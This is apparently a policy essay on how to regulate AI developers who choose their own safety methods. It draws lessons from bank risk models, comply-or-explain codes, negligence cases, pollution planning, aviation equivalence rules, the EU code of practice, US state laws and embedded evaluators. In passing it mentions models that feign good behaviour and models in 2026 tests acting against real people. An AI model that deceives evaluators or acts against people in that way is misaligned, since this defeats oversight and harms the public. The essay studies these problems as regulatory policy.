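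In the Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013), 32 banks assessed the risk of lending to many of the same borrowers. The banks ranked the borrowers in much the same order but disagreed about the overall level of risk. For a bank with a capital ratio of 10%, the choice of method could move the reported ratio by as much as two percentage points in either direction, though most banks fell within a narrower range.

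A threefold difference on identical investments is alarming, but it does not show which bank was careless, because honest experts can disagree about rare losses. The committee did not try to judge whose model was right. Behn and colleagues could go further because they had a record of which borrowers defaulted.

### The case against identical models

The Basel Committee wrote in its second report on market risk that some diversity in banks' models was desirable, because banks that all modelled risk in the same way could make the financial system less stable. Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues (2001) had made a similar argument in *An Academic Response to Basel II*, before the new rules took effect. They objected that the usual models treat risk as something banks observe but do not influence, even though banks' reactions can cause a crash.

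Suppose share prices fall and become more volatile. Every bank's model then gives a higher estimate of risk, and every bank sells shares to reduce it. The sales push prices lower, which raises the estimates again, and the banks sell more. If some banks used models that reacted more slowly, they might hold on to their shares or even buy, and the fall could stop. Selling may be prudent for each bank, but when they all sell, they can cause the losses they were trying to avoid.

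This is a good reason for banks to use different models, but not for them to report too little risk, since a model can be both unusual and cautious. Behn and colleagues found errors mostly in the direction that saved banks capital, which is not the kind of variety Daníelsson and colleagues had in mind. The mechanism also depends on banks trading in the same markets. AI developers who share a safety method risk sharing its flaws, but they have no obvious equivalent of a wave of forced sales.

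### A minimum that does not depend on the model

During the financial crisis, many people lost faith in the capital figures that banks reported, according to the Basel Committee's *Basel III* (2017). The document revised the rules to reduce excessive differences between banks. The Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee, explained in a summary that banks have an incentive to minimise their risk weights when their own models determine the required capital. It also noted that some kinds of loan default too rarely to be modelled reliably.

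The revision kept internal models but limited how much banks could gain from them. Under the new "output floor", a bank's total risk-weighted assets, which determine its required capital, cannot be less than 72.5% of what the standard calculation gives. If the standard calculation gives €100 billion and the bank's own models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. With a 10% capital requirement, the floor raises the capital it needs from €6 billion to €7.25 billion. Euromoney's *Banks breathe a little sigh of relief as Basel III is completed* reports that disagreement over the level of the floor delayed the reforms by a year.

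A floor like this lets banks choose their own method while limiting the harm a bad choice can do. But two banks whose models give €60 billion and €70 billion both end up at €72.5 billion, so the more cautious bank gains nothing from its caution. When the floor sets the requirement for many banks, those requirements all depend on the same standard calculation, which removes some of the diversity the committee wanted to keep. And a bank that needs the full €100 billion can still report €73 billion and stay above the floor.

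The floor also has to be based on something the bank does not control. In the 2013 test with 17 banks, supervisors already required a minimum charge for one complex kind of investment, but banks calculated it partly from their own estimates of default. The minimum varied more from bank to bank than the charges produced by the models it was supposed to limit.

Regulators are still arguing about the output floor. The United States has rejected it, which leaves the European Union with difficult decisions about its own version (Wilkes, 2026, *Europe’s next chore*). France's banking regulator wants permanent changes to the European floor, but supervisors in Finland and the Netherlands have resisted (Wilkes, 2026, *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU’s output floor*). A deputy head of the French regulator has argued that supervisors have already dealt with the unwanted variation by reviewing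 and repairing banks' models (Alexander, 2026, *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms*).

### Does a tougher supervisor help?

Evidence from the euro area partly supports the French argument, because a change of supervisor alone made large banks report more risk. In 2014 the European Central Bank took over supervision of banks with more than about €30 billion in assets, while national supervisors kept the smaller ones. The rules for calculating capital stayed the same. Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022), in *Supranational Supervision*, compared how German banks in the two groups rated the same firms before and after the change.

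Under the national supervisor, large banks had reported risk weights 8.2 percentage points lower than small banks did for the same firm, even though the large banks lost more on those loans. After the change, the large banks' risk weights rose by about seven points relative to the small banks', and the gap disappeared. Haselmann and colleagues found no similar leniency towards banks in trouble. They concluded that the national supervisor had favoured large banks, perhaps because of close relationships with them.

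The stricter supervisor knew less about the banks, though. Large banks' models became worse at distinguishing good borrowers from bad ones among the safer loans. These banks also cut their lending, especially to riskier firms, and some of that business moved to smaller banks that the new supervisor did not oversee. If the same happened in AI, close supervision of the leading companies could push dangerous work towards developers that nobody supervises. Small banks are easier to close safely than large ones, but that might not be true of a small AI developer with a dangerous system.

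### Companies that had to comply or explain

Under Britain's "comply or explain" approach to corporate governance, a company may ignore a recommendation if it tells its shareholders why. The shareholders, rather than a supervisor, are meant to judge whether its reasons are good enough. The Combined Code, in force from 1998, recommended among other things that outsiders make up at least a third of a company's board and that directors' contracts require no more than a year's notice. The flexibility was meant to let companies adapt the recommendations to their circumstances, whereas a rigid law might encourage superficial compliance.

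Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2005), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, checked how 245 large non-financial companies responded to eight provisions of the UK's corporate governance code between 1998 and 2004. In 10,288 checks, they found 8,712 cases of compliance and 1,576 departures. Companies gave no reason for 17% of the departures, although the code required one.

Most of the reasons companies gave were weak. The pest control company Rentokil Initial wrote only that longer contracts were in its best interests. By contrast, the drug company GlaxoSmithKline said it needed longer contracts to protect its intellectual property when executives left, which Arcot and colleagues counted as a good explanation. Of every ten cases of noncompliance, roughly two had no explanation, six had an unconvincing one, and two had a reason that was specific to the company and that readers could check.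 Even this count is generous, because Arcot and colleagues did not judge whether the specific reasons made business sense.

Companies typically repeated the same poor explanation every year until they gave in and complied, rather than using the flexibility to adjust to changing circumstances as its supporters had hoped. Shareholders mostly ignored the explanations and put pressure on companies only after bad results. The supermarket chain Morrison departed from six of the eight provisions and explained itself badly or not at all. Its shareholders apparently did not object until it issued its first profit warning in July 2004. Morrison appointed its first outside director eight months later.

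Although companies were free to depart from the code, average compliance with its eight provisions rose from 77% to 91% over the period. Shares in companies that complied did not earn significantly more than shares in those that did not. But shares in companies that complied or gave specific reasons for departing, taken together, earned over 12% a year more than shares in companies that gave vague reasons or none, after adjusting for company size and the ratio of book value to market value. Arcot and colleagues did not adjust for the tendency of rising shares to keep rising, so the real difference may be smaller. Still, the comparison suggests that outsiders can learn more from how well a company explains a departure than from the departure itself.

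Seven years later, the Financial Reporting Council, which is responsible for the code, defended the system in *What constitutes an explanation under Comply or Explain* (2012). It cited a finding that Britain's 350 largest companies together followed 96% of the provisions that applied to them, and doubted that formal regulation could be worth its cost if it only raised that figure by four percentage points. That is a sensible defence when a badly governed company mainly harms its own shareholders, but in a weakest-link structure the missing 4% could account for most of the danger. The council also conceded that a few notorious departures could undermine support for the whole approach.

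### What courts accept from a professional

Courts face a similar problem when they judge a professional whose colleagues disagree about the right method. Varian's rule of due care assumes that a court can set the standard correctly, but a judge who is not a doctor may not be able to tell which of two treatments is better.

The English case of Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee (1957) gave doctors considerable freedom to choose their methods. John Bolam, a psychiatric patient, suffered serious fractures during electroconvulsive therapy. Staff had not given him a muscle relaxant or held him down during the convulsions. Some doctors routinely used the drug, while others avoided it because of its risks. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice accepted as proper by "a responsible body of medical men skilled in that particular art", even if other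 doctors favor a different practice. The jury found for the hospital.

The Bolam rule protects a careful doctor who follows a minority practice, and it lets medicine develop without judges deciding which practice is best. But it can also protect less safe methods, because a defendant has to show only that responsible practitioners accept the method, not that it was as safe as the usual one. Critics complained that this let the profession set its own standard, since a hospital could usually find respectable experts to defend what it had done.

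The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, limited the rule in Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority (1997). A doctor had failed to attend a two-year-old boy with breathing difficulties, and he suffered severe brain damage. The hospital accepted that she should have come, but argued that she would not have put a tube into his airway anyway, and that this would have been proper. Expert witnesses disagreed about whether it would have been. The court held that expert support is not enough if the opinion has no logical basis, and that the experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits. It expected judges to reject expert opinion only rarely, and it accepted the hospital's experts here.

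Bolitho deals with an unreasonable minority, but the majority can be wrong too. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), an American appeals court considered the loss of two coal barges in a storm off the east coast. The tugs towing them had no working radio, so their crews missed forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still ruled that the tugs were unseaworthy, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt new devices. He wrote that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

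These cases show what courts will accept. They don't measure how patients or sailors fared under each rule, so they are weaker evidence than the banking studies about how freedom of method affects safety. But they show that a legal system can respect disagreement without accepting every practice that has defenders. Under a rule like Bolam, an AI developer could probably find qualified researchers to support almost any serious method, because the field has so little settled practice. Under Bolitho, a court could ask whether those researchers had compared the method's risks with those of the alternatives. The T.J. Hooper would help a court reject a different excuse, that no other developer takes the precaution either. No company in the Future of Life Institute's index scored above a D+ on existential safety, so matching the rest of the industry would be a poor defence. However, radios were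 cheap and plainly useful, and a judge would find it harder to blame a developer for omitting an expensive safety method of uncertain value.

### Factories that wrote their own plans

Letting firms choose their own methods worked better in American pollution control. In the 1990s, 14 states adopted laws that required factories to plan how to reduce toxic chemicals, without telling them which techniques to use or how much to cut. Each plant had to study its own production, find ways to reduce the chemicals and set its own goals. In Massachusetts, for example, a certified planner had to approve the plan, but the plant did not have to carry it out. The reasoning was that a plant's engineers know far more about its processes than a regulator does, and that once they had looked for savings they would want to make them.

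In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, Lori Bennear (2007) used data on about 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare changes at plants in the 14 states that required plans for reducing pollution with changes at plants elsewhere. Plants that had to write plans reduced the total weight of toxic chemicals they released by more than other plants did. They were also more likely to change their production so that it created less pollution.

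Bennear could make this comparison because a separate federal law already required plants across the country to report their toxic releases, in pounds, to a public register every year. Plants could use any technique but had no say in how the results were publicly measured. A plant's plan also didn't reduce its legal obligations, whereas a German bank's estimate directly reduced the capital it had to hold.

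Plants report their own figures to the register, and a plant that uses less than a certain amount of a chemical does not have to report it, so some of the improvement may not be real. A pound of one chemical can also be far more dangerous than a pound of another. Bennear measured the typical effect on thousands of plants. Pollution from different plants largely adds up, so an average improvement is valuable even if the dirtiest plant ignores its plan. An average improvement would be much less reassuring if the dirtiest plant could cause a disaster for everyone.

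### Why some of these freedoms worked better than others

None of these studies separates approving of many methods from simply permitting them, so they can't show how much of the harm came from approval giving cover to weaker methods. They do help explain when letting firms choose their own methods leads to weaker protection.

Observable results help, but somebody also has to act on them. Supervisors of German banks had plenty of defaults to count. If a bank's models predict a default rate of 1.8% for 50,000 loans, 900 borrowers should default. If 1,250 default (2.5%), the gap is far too large to be chance, so either the models are wrong or the economy has changed. Yet the banks' estimates stayed too low every year from 2008 to 2012, through both a recession and a recovery. The supervisor's later change of approach had more effect than the default counts did.

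A common standard was also not enough by itself. British companies were all subject to the same code, and anyone could see which provisions they had not followed. They got away with weak explanations because the shareholders who were supposed to judge those explanations had little interest in doing so while profits were good. In the American states, by contrast, plants faced a common measure of actual pollution, which was harder to satisfy with a well-written explanation.

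AI developers lack a comparable measure for the worst dangers, because there is no record of catastrophes to check their estimates against. The nearest equivalent to the Basel Committee's shared portfolios is a set of simulated scenarios by Järviniemi and colleagues, who tried it on only two companies' models. Regulators also have no standard calculation of catastrophic risk on which to base a floor like the 72.5% one for banks.

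Few supervisors can demand evidence from AI developers and reject a weak answer. Outside assessors depend on the access that companies choose to give them, and Anthropic's own managers ordinarily approve its risk assessments. The four companies in the index that have not published a framework do not yet meet even the "explain" part of comply or explain.

AI developers' incentives also resemble those of the banks more than those of the factories. A developer's own tests usually determine which safeguards its model needs, so a test that finds less danger saves the developer money and time, just as a lower estimate of default risk let a bank hold less capital. A developer can benefit without falsifying anything, by choosing a test that is less likely to bring out a model's full abilities or by stopping once the result is convenient. German banks understated their risk even though supervisors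 had to approve their risk models, and most AI developers choose their tests without needing anyone's approval.

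## What should be asked of a careless developer: the best method, any method or a proven equal?

Since most AI developers don't need a supervisor's approval, anyone who wants a careless one to do better has to decide what to demand. A regulator, a large customer or a group of researchers could insist on the best known method. They could welcome any method that lowers the risk. Or they could let the developer use its own method once it has proved that the method protects at least as well as the accepted one.

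### Insisting on the best method

Requiring the best method offers the largest reduction in risk. In the industry with one developer at 15% and four at 1% or less, a method that brought the careless developer down to 1% would cut the total risk from 16.4% to 2.7%. The requirement is also fairly easy to enforce, because inspectors know what to look for and the developer can't argue that its method is merely different.

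But a law that requires a specific method may keep it in place after people find a flaw in it. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) points out that AI can change enormously in the several years that the US Congress may need to pass a law. A law written in 2023 might have required filters on a chatbot's answers. Those filters would have done little about the models in AISI's 2026 tests, which worked unattended and acted against real people on the internet. And if the required method had a hidden flaw, every developer would share it.

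The developer may also refuse to use the best method, which may be expensive, slow down releases or require a different system design. A developer that is beyond the regulator's reach, or that finds the fine cheaper than the method, can then carry on with no protection.

### When any method is better than none

Public health workers have the same problem with people who inject drugs. Many of these people will not accept treatment that requires them to stop but will accept clean needles, which protect them from HIV. Offering the needles is an example of harm reduction, which means settling for a smaller improvement that people will accept.

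Suppose a careless developer carries a 20% risk. The best method would remove 90% of that risk, but there is only a 10% chance that the developer will adopt it. A weaker method would remove 40%, and the chance of adoption is 80%. If a is the chance of adoption and f is the share of the risk that the method removes, the expected risk is

20% × (1 − a × f).

Insisting on the best method leaves an expected risk of 18.2%, and asking for the weaker one leaves 13.6%. Insisting on the best method would do as well only if the developer's chance of adopting it rose from 10% to about 36%.

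The right demand therefore depends on who is asking. A regulator that can stop a release may push the chance of adoption far above 36%, while a researcher with no power over the company probably can't. Someone could, without contradicting themselves, campaign for a strict law and help a developer adopt a more modest safety method until it passes.

Asking for the best method first and offering the weaker one after a refusal would lower the expected risk to 12.4%, but only if the developer doesn't expect the second offer. A developer that expects it has no reason to accept the first, and the expected risk returns to 13.6%.

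The greater danger is that the weaker method becomes the accepted norm. Suppose there are four careful developers alongside the careless one, each using the best method and carrying a 2% risk. If the risks are independent, the total risk is 24.6% when people insist on the best method and 20.3% when they accept the weaker one. But if accepting it leads one careful developer to switch, that developer's risk rises to 12% and the total to 28.4%. If all four switch, the total is 48.2%. Accepting the weaker method is a mistake if the chance that it leads one careful developer to switch is more than about 52%, or if the chance that it leads all four to switch is more than about 15%.

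The careless developer may also stay with the weaker method permanently. Suppose pressure for the best method has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, but ends once people accept the weaker one. Insisting on the best method then gives the lower risk from the fifth period onwards, if the world survives that long.

A regulator can limit both dangers by approving the weaker method only for a developer that has nothing better in place, and only until a fixed date. It could also publish an estimate of how much protection the weaker method lacks, so that other companies could not cite the approval as an endorsement.

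### Giving safety tools away

Careful developers can also make the best method easier to adopt. In the economic models, they gain by paying part of a careless developer's costs, and sharing safety tools is a practical way to do this without sending a competitor money. If free tools raised the chance of adoption from 10% to 40%, the expected risk would fall to 12.8%, which is lower than with the weaker method, and nobody would have to approve a lower standard.

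Some organisations already share safety tools for free. In 2023 Meta released Llama Guard, a model that checks whether requests and answers are safe, and in 2024 AISI released Inspect, its software for testing models. The European Union's code of practice for complying with its AI Act includes offering such tools to others among its examples of safety measures. It also encourages developers to share their testing methods and equipment.

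AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a more forceful version. The government would require leading companies to spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety research, starting at perhaps 5% and rising to 25%, and to publish the results and most of the code. A company could instead donate the computing power to nonprofit safety groups. Publication is mainly meant to stop companies from passing off ordinary product research as safety work, since they would be giving that research to their competitors. It would also give careless developers a steady supply of free methods. The group acknowledges that if companies had to publish too much, they might keep their most advanced systems out of the research, which would make the results less useful.

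Free software doesn't remove the main costs of safety. OpenAI's new monitoring reportedly had a computing overhead of about 20%, and a developer given the same monitor for free would still pay for that computing. It would also need staff to read the warnings and managers willing to delay a release because of them. Free tools are most useful to a developer that is willing to protect the public but can't afford to, and least useful to one that doubts the danger.

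### Asking for proof of equal protection

Under an equivalence test, a developer may use a different method only after showing that it protects at least as well as the accepted one. The test allows methods that fail in different circumstances but excludes those that are simply worse.

A clean record is almost no evidence of which method is safer, so whoever has the burden of proof will usually lose. Almost any method will pass if a regulator must prove that an unusual method is worse, but almost none will if the developer must prove that its method is as good.

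British workplace law puts most of the burden on the employer. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Health and Safety Executive inspectors start from "relevant good practice", meaning precautions that the agency recognises as satisfying the law for a particular kind of work. An employer may take other precautions, but must then assure the inspector that they leave no more risk than good practice would. In a prosecution, an employer that departed from an officially approved code must satisfy the court that it complied with the law in some other way. It must also prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable, a burden the Court of Appeal upheld in 2002, partly because employers know their own operations better than prosecutors do. AI developers also know their own operations better than prosecutors do.

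Like the judge in The T.J. Hooper, the Health and Safety Executive warns that a practice can be universal in an industry without being good practice.

In American aviation, a manufacturer that doesn't meet a design rule can ask the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to find that other features provide an "equivalent level of safety". The rules required small aeroplanes like the Cirrus SR20 to be able to recover from a spin. Cirrus instead offered a wing that resists spinning and a parachute that lowers the whole aircraft to the ground, and the FAA accepted this in 1998. In the early years some pilots crashed without using the parachute, and the safety record improved after instructors taught pilots to use it sooner. A regulator that approves an unusual AI safety method would also have to check how people use it, because a monitor doesn't help if staff ignore its warnings.

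Both systems compare a departure with a detailed rule or an established practice. AI regulators have much less to compare with.

### What AI laws ask for now

The safety chapter of the European *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains a version of each of the three demands. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and colleagues led the groups that wrote the chapter.

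The code requires developers to use the best testing methods. According to METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), tests must be at least "state-of-the-art", which the code defines as going beyond best practice. The code's preamble allows a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out a serious risk.

The code uses an equivalence test for measures that protect model files. An appendix lists these measures and the objectives they serve. A developer may replace a listed measure with one that achieves the same objective, but must justify the replacement in a report to the EU's AI Office. The preamble also suggests that if a developer demonstrates equal or better safety by a more efficient method, others should consider adopting it.

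The code's rules on safeguards for a model's behaviour come closest to accepting any method. They give examples, such as filtering answers or limiting access to vetted users, and require developers to choose "appropriate" measures that can withstand attack. A developer may proceed only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable under criteria it writes itself. It must justify these criteria to the AI Office and include a safety margin.

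CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a minimum standard of practice. Every developer that signs must test its models, set limits and report on them. But two developers could follow the same steps and accept different levels of risk, so the description fits the procedure better than the protection it provides. The code also lets small and medium-sized companies give less detail in their reports. This spares them paperwork, but a company's size is a poor guide to how much harm its model could do.

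Signing the code is voluntary. xAI signed the safety chapter, Mistral signed the whole code, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the AI Act, but can show its compliance in other ways. The think tank interface (2025) expected non-signers to face closer scrutiny, which would give careless developers a reason to sign. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

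American state laws require less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", but not to meet any particular standard. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million, so the penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

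New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. They must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated a version closer to California's law, without the ban.

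Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and it adds yearly independent audits from 2028. An audit can stop a company from publishing one policy and following another. But if the auditor only checks whether a company follows its own framework, a company with an undemanding framework can pass every year.

| Rule | Does it set a level of protection? | Which careless developers does it reach? |
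|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Partly. Developers must reduce serious risks, but they define what is acceptable | Any that offer a sufficiently powerful model in the EU, whether or not they signed the code |
| California's SB 53 | No. Developers must publish and follow their own framework | Those with revenue above $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | No. Developers must publish their own framework | Those with revenue above $500 million |
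| Illinois's SB 315 | No, but independent auditors check developers from 2028 | Large developers |

The revenue threshold in the state laws could miss the least careful developer. A laboratory that gives its models away may earn too little to fall under the laws' main duties, however capable the models are. The European rules depend on how powerful a model is, and they can cover a Chinese developer that offers its model in Europe. The European Commission would still find it hard to enforce an order against a company with no staff or assets there, or to recall a model that people have already downloaded.

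### Can anyone show that two methods are equal?

Critics of equivalence tests can object that nobody can prove two methods equal without a good measure of risk, which AI lacks for the worst dangers. But an equivalence test only has to compare two methods, so it needs less than a full estimate of risk. For example, the banks that assessed the same borrowers in 2013 disagreed about the overall level of risk but ranked the borrowers in much the same order.

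Testers can make such a comparison for some AI safeguards. Suppose they try 10,000 times to get dangerous instructions from a model protected by the accepted filter and 10,000 times from one protected by an unusual alternative, and 100 attempts (1%) succeed in each case. They can then be 95% confident that the alternative is at most about a quarter of a percentage point worse. Drug regulators use the same reasoning when they approve a new medicine because a trial has shown that it is not meaningfully worse than the existing one. But testers who have spent years attacking filters may not know how to attack something new, so an unfamiliar method could look stronger than it is.

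A method that is supposed to stop a model from feigning good behaviour may have no failures that anyone can count. Testing alone can't show that critical aircraft software is safe enough either, so the industry's standard, DO-178C, sets objectives for how engineers specify, review and test their programs. It sets more objectives for software whose failure would be more dangerous. Engineers can propose another method if they show how it meets the objectives. The EU code's rule on security measures works in much the same way.

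Regulators can compare methods by their objectives without measuring total risk, but they still have to know that meeting the objectives makes a system safe. In aviation, they have learned this from decades of flights and accident investigations. For an AI system more capable than any before it, they would have to rely on judgement.

DeepSeek and Mistral would fail an equivalence test even without a way to measure equivalence, because they have not published a framework. The test is harder to apply to developers that present serious evidence for an unusual method, and many of those may be reasonably careful.

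Equal protection may also be too little. A test that compares every method with the accepted one will pass methods that are just as bad, and no leading developer got more than a D+ for its plans to control very advanced AI. A minimum standard could avoid this by setting a maximum level of risk. In one of the AI Futures Project's proposals, independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk, and the government would require every company to stay below a limit, for example a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month. Companies could use any method that kept them below the limit.

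The group admits that 1% is enormously high. By comparison, the FAA limits an aircraft's chance of catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight hour. Three companies that each ran a 1% monthly risk would together have about a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe within 17 months. With four companies, the chance would be about 50%. A limit on each company therefore doesn't limit the total risk unless the government tightens that limit whenever another capable developer appears.

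### Licensed tests and embedded evaluators

In November 2026 Amodei proposed that the US government take over much of the judging. He wrote that even if most companies operate safely, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test every frontier model (the most capable of the time). The government could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Companies would also have to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access.

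These rules would let developers choose their methods but not decide whether the results were good enough. Amodei also wants developers to remain liable for carelessness. Mowshowitz quotes him arguing that obeying the new law should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Government approval would then not be a complete defence.

Embedded evaluators could see things that a test of the finished model would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the most severe dangers may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and that testing final versions could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. A careless company is likely to have weak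 procedures, and an evaluator can check them without knowing the probability of a catastrophe.

The first results show both the value and the limits of such access. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The next month, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

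Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. METR also reports that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it too. If skilled evaluators with deep access to a cooperative company are this unsure, they would struggle to prove that a careless company's unusual method was as good as the accepted one.

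Anthropic could have vetoed publication of an earlier, lighter review, though Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) write in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that it removed nothing. The EU code gives companies less control over outside evaluators who test models already on the market. A company can delay publication of their findings for at most 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing a finding would increase the danger.

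Another weakness is that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

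An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports pooled funding. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) instead randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report an illegal level of pollution as legal, and the factories reduced their pollution. An evaluator's judgement about an AI model is harder to recheck than smoke, which anyone with the right instrument could measure again. A regulator could still ask a second evaluator to review the same evidence.

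The AI Futures Project has become more doubtful about letting such judgements decide what a company may do. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) considers a rule under which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and must stop development if it cannot. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements, under heavy pressure to let development continue. Companies might then carry on as dangerously as before, with official approval to show their critics.

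This is a more serious form of the argument about cover, because an auditor's approval would protect a careless company from criticism far better than researchers' general support for variety would. Westover also worries that vague standards would let regulators favour some companies. He points out that a rule about deploying models does nothing about poor security, which could let somebody steal a dangerous model, or the methods for building one, before the company deploys anything.

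He would prefer temporary limits that inspectors can check without estimating risk. For example, the government could ban companies from using any model less than six months old in AI research, or limit the computing power they use for such research. The limits would apply to every company regardless of its safety methods, so a careless developer could not escape them by arguing that its method was just as good. But a developer that waits six months and then deploys a dangerous system has only delayed the danger, unless somebody uses the time to improve its weak safeguards. Fixed limits also don't reward a company for choosing a safer but more expensive design. The AI Futures Project had earlier counted such a reward as an advantage of judging risk directly.

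The two sides are closer than this suggests. Lifland, of the same group, supports Amodei's proposals for risk assessments, mandatory testing and embedded evaluators. He thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable for now, but agrees the government should be able to block models, because companies can't be trusted to weigh the public's interest against their own. Amodei, for his part, also wants a waiting period before companies use new models in AI research. They disagree mainly about how much weight a favourable assessment should carry while the science behind it is so immature.

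The burden of proof matters here as much as in an equivalence test. If developers may deploy a model unless auditors can show that it is dangerous, Westover's fear is likely to come true, because careless developers will benefit from every uncertainty. If developers must first make a compelling case that the model is safe, and Westover is right that nobody can yet make one, the rule would stop careful and careless developers alike from deploying any model capable enough to be dangerous.
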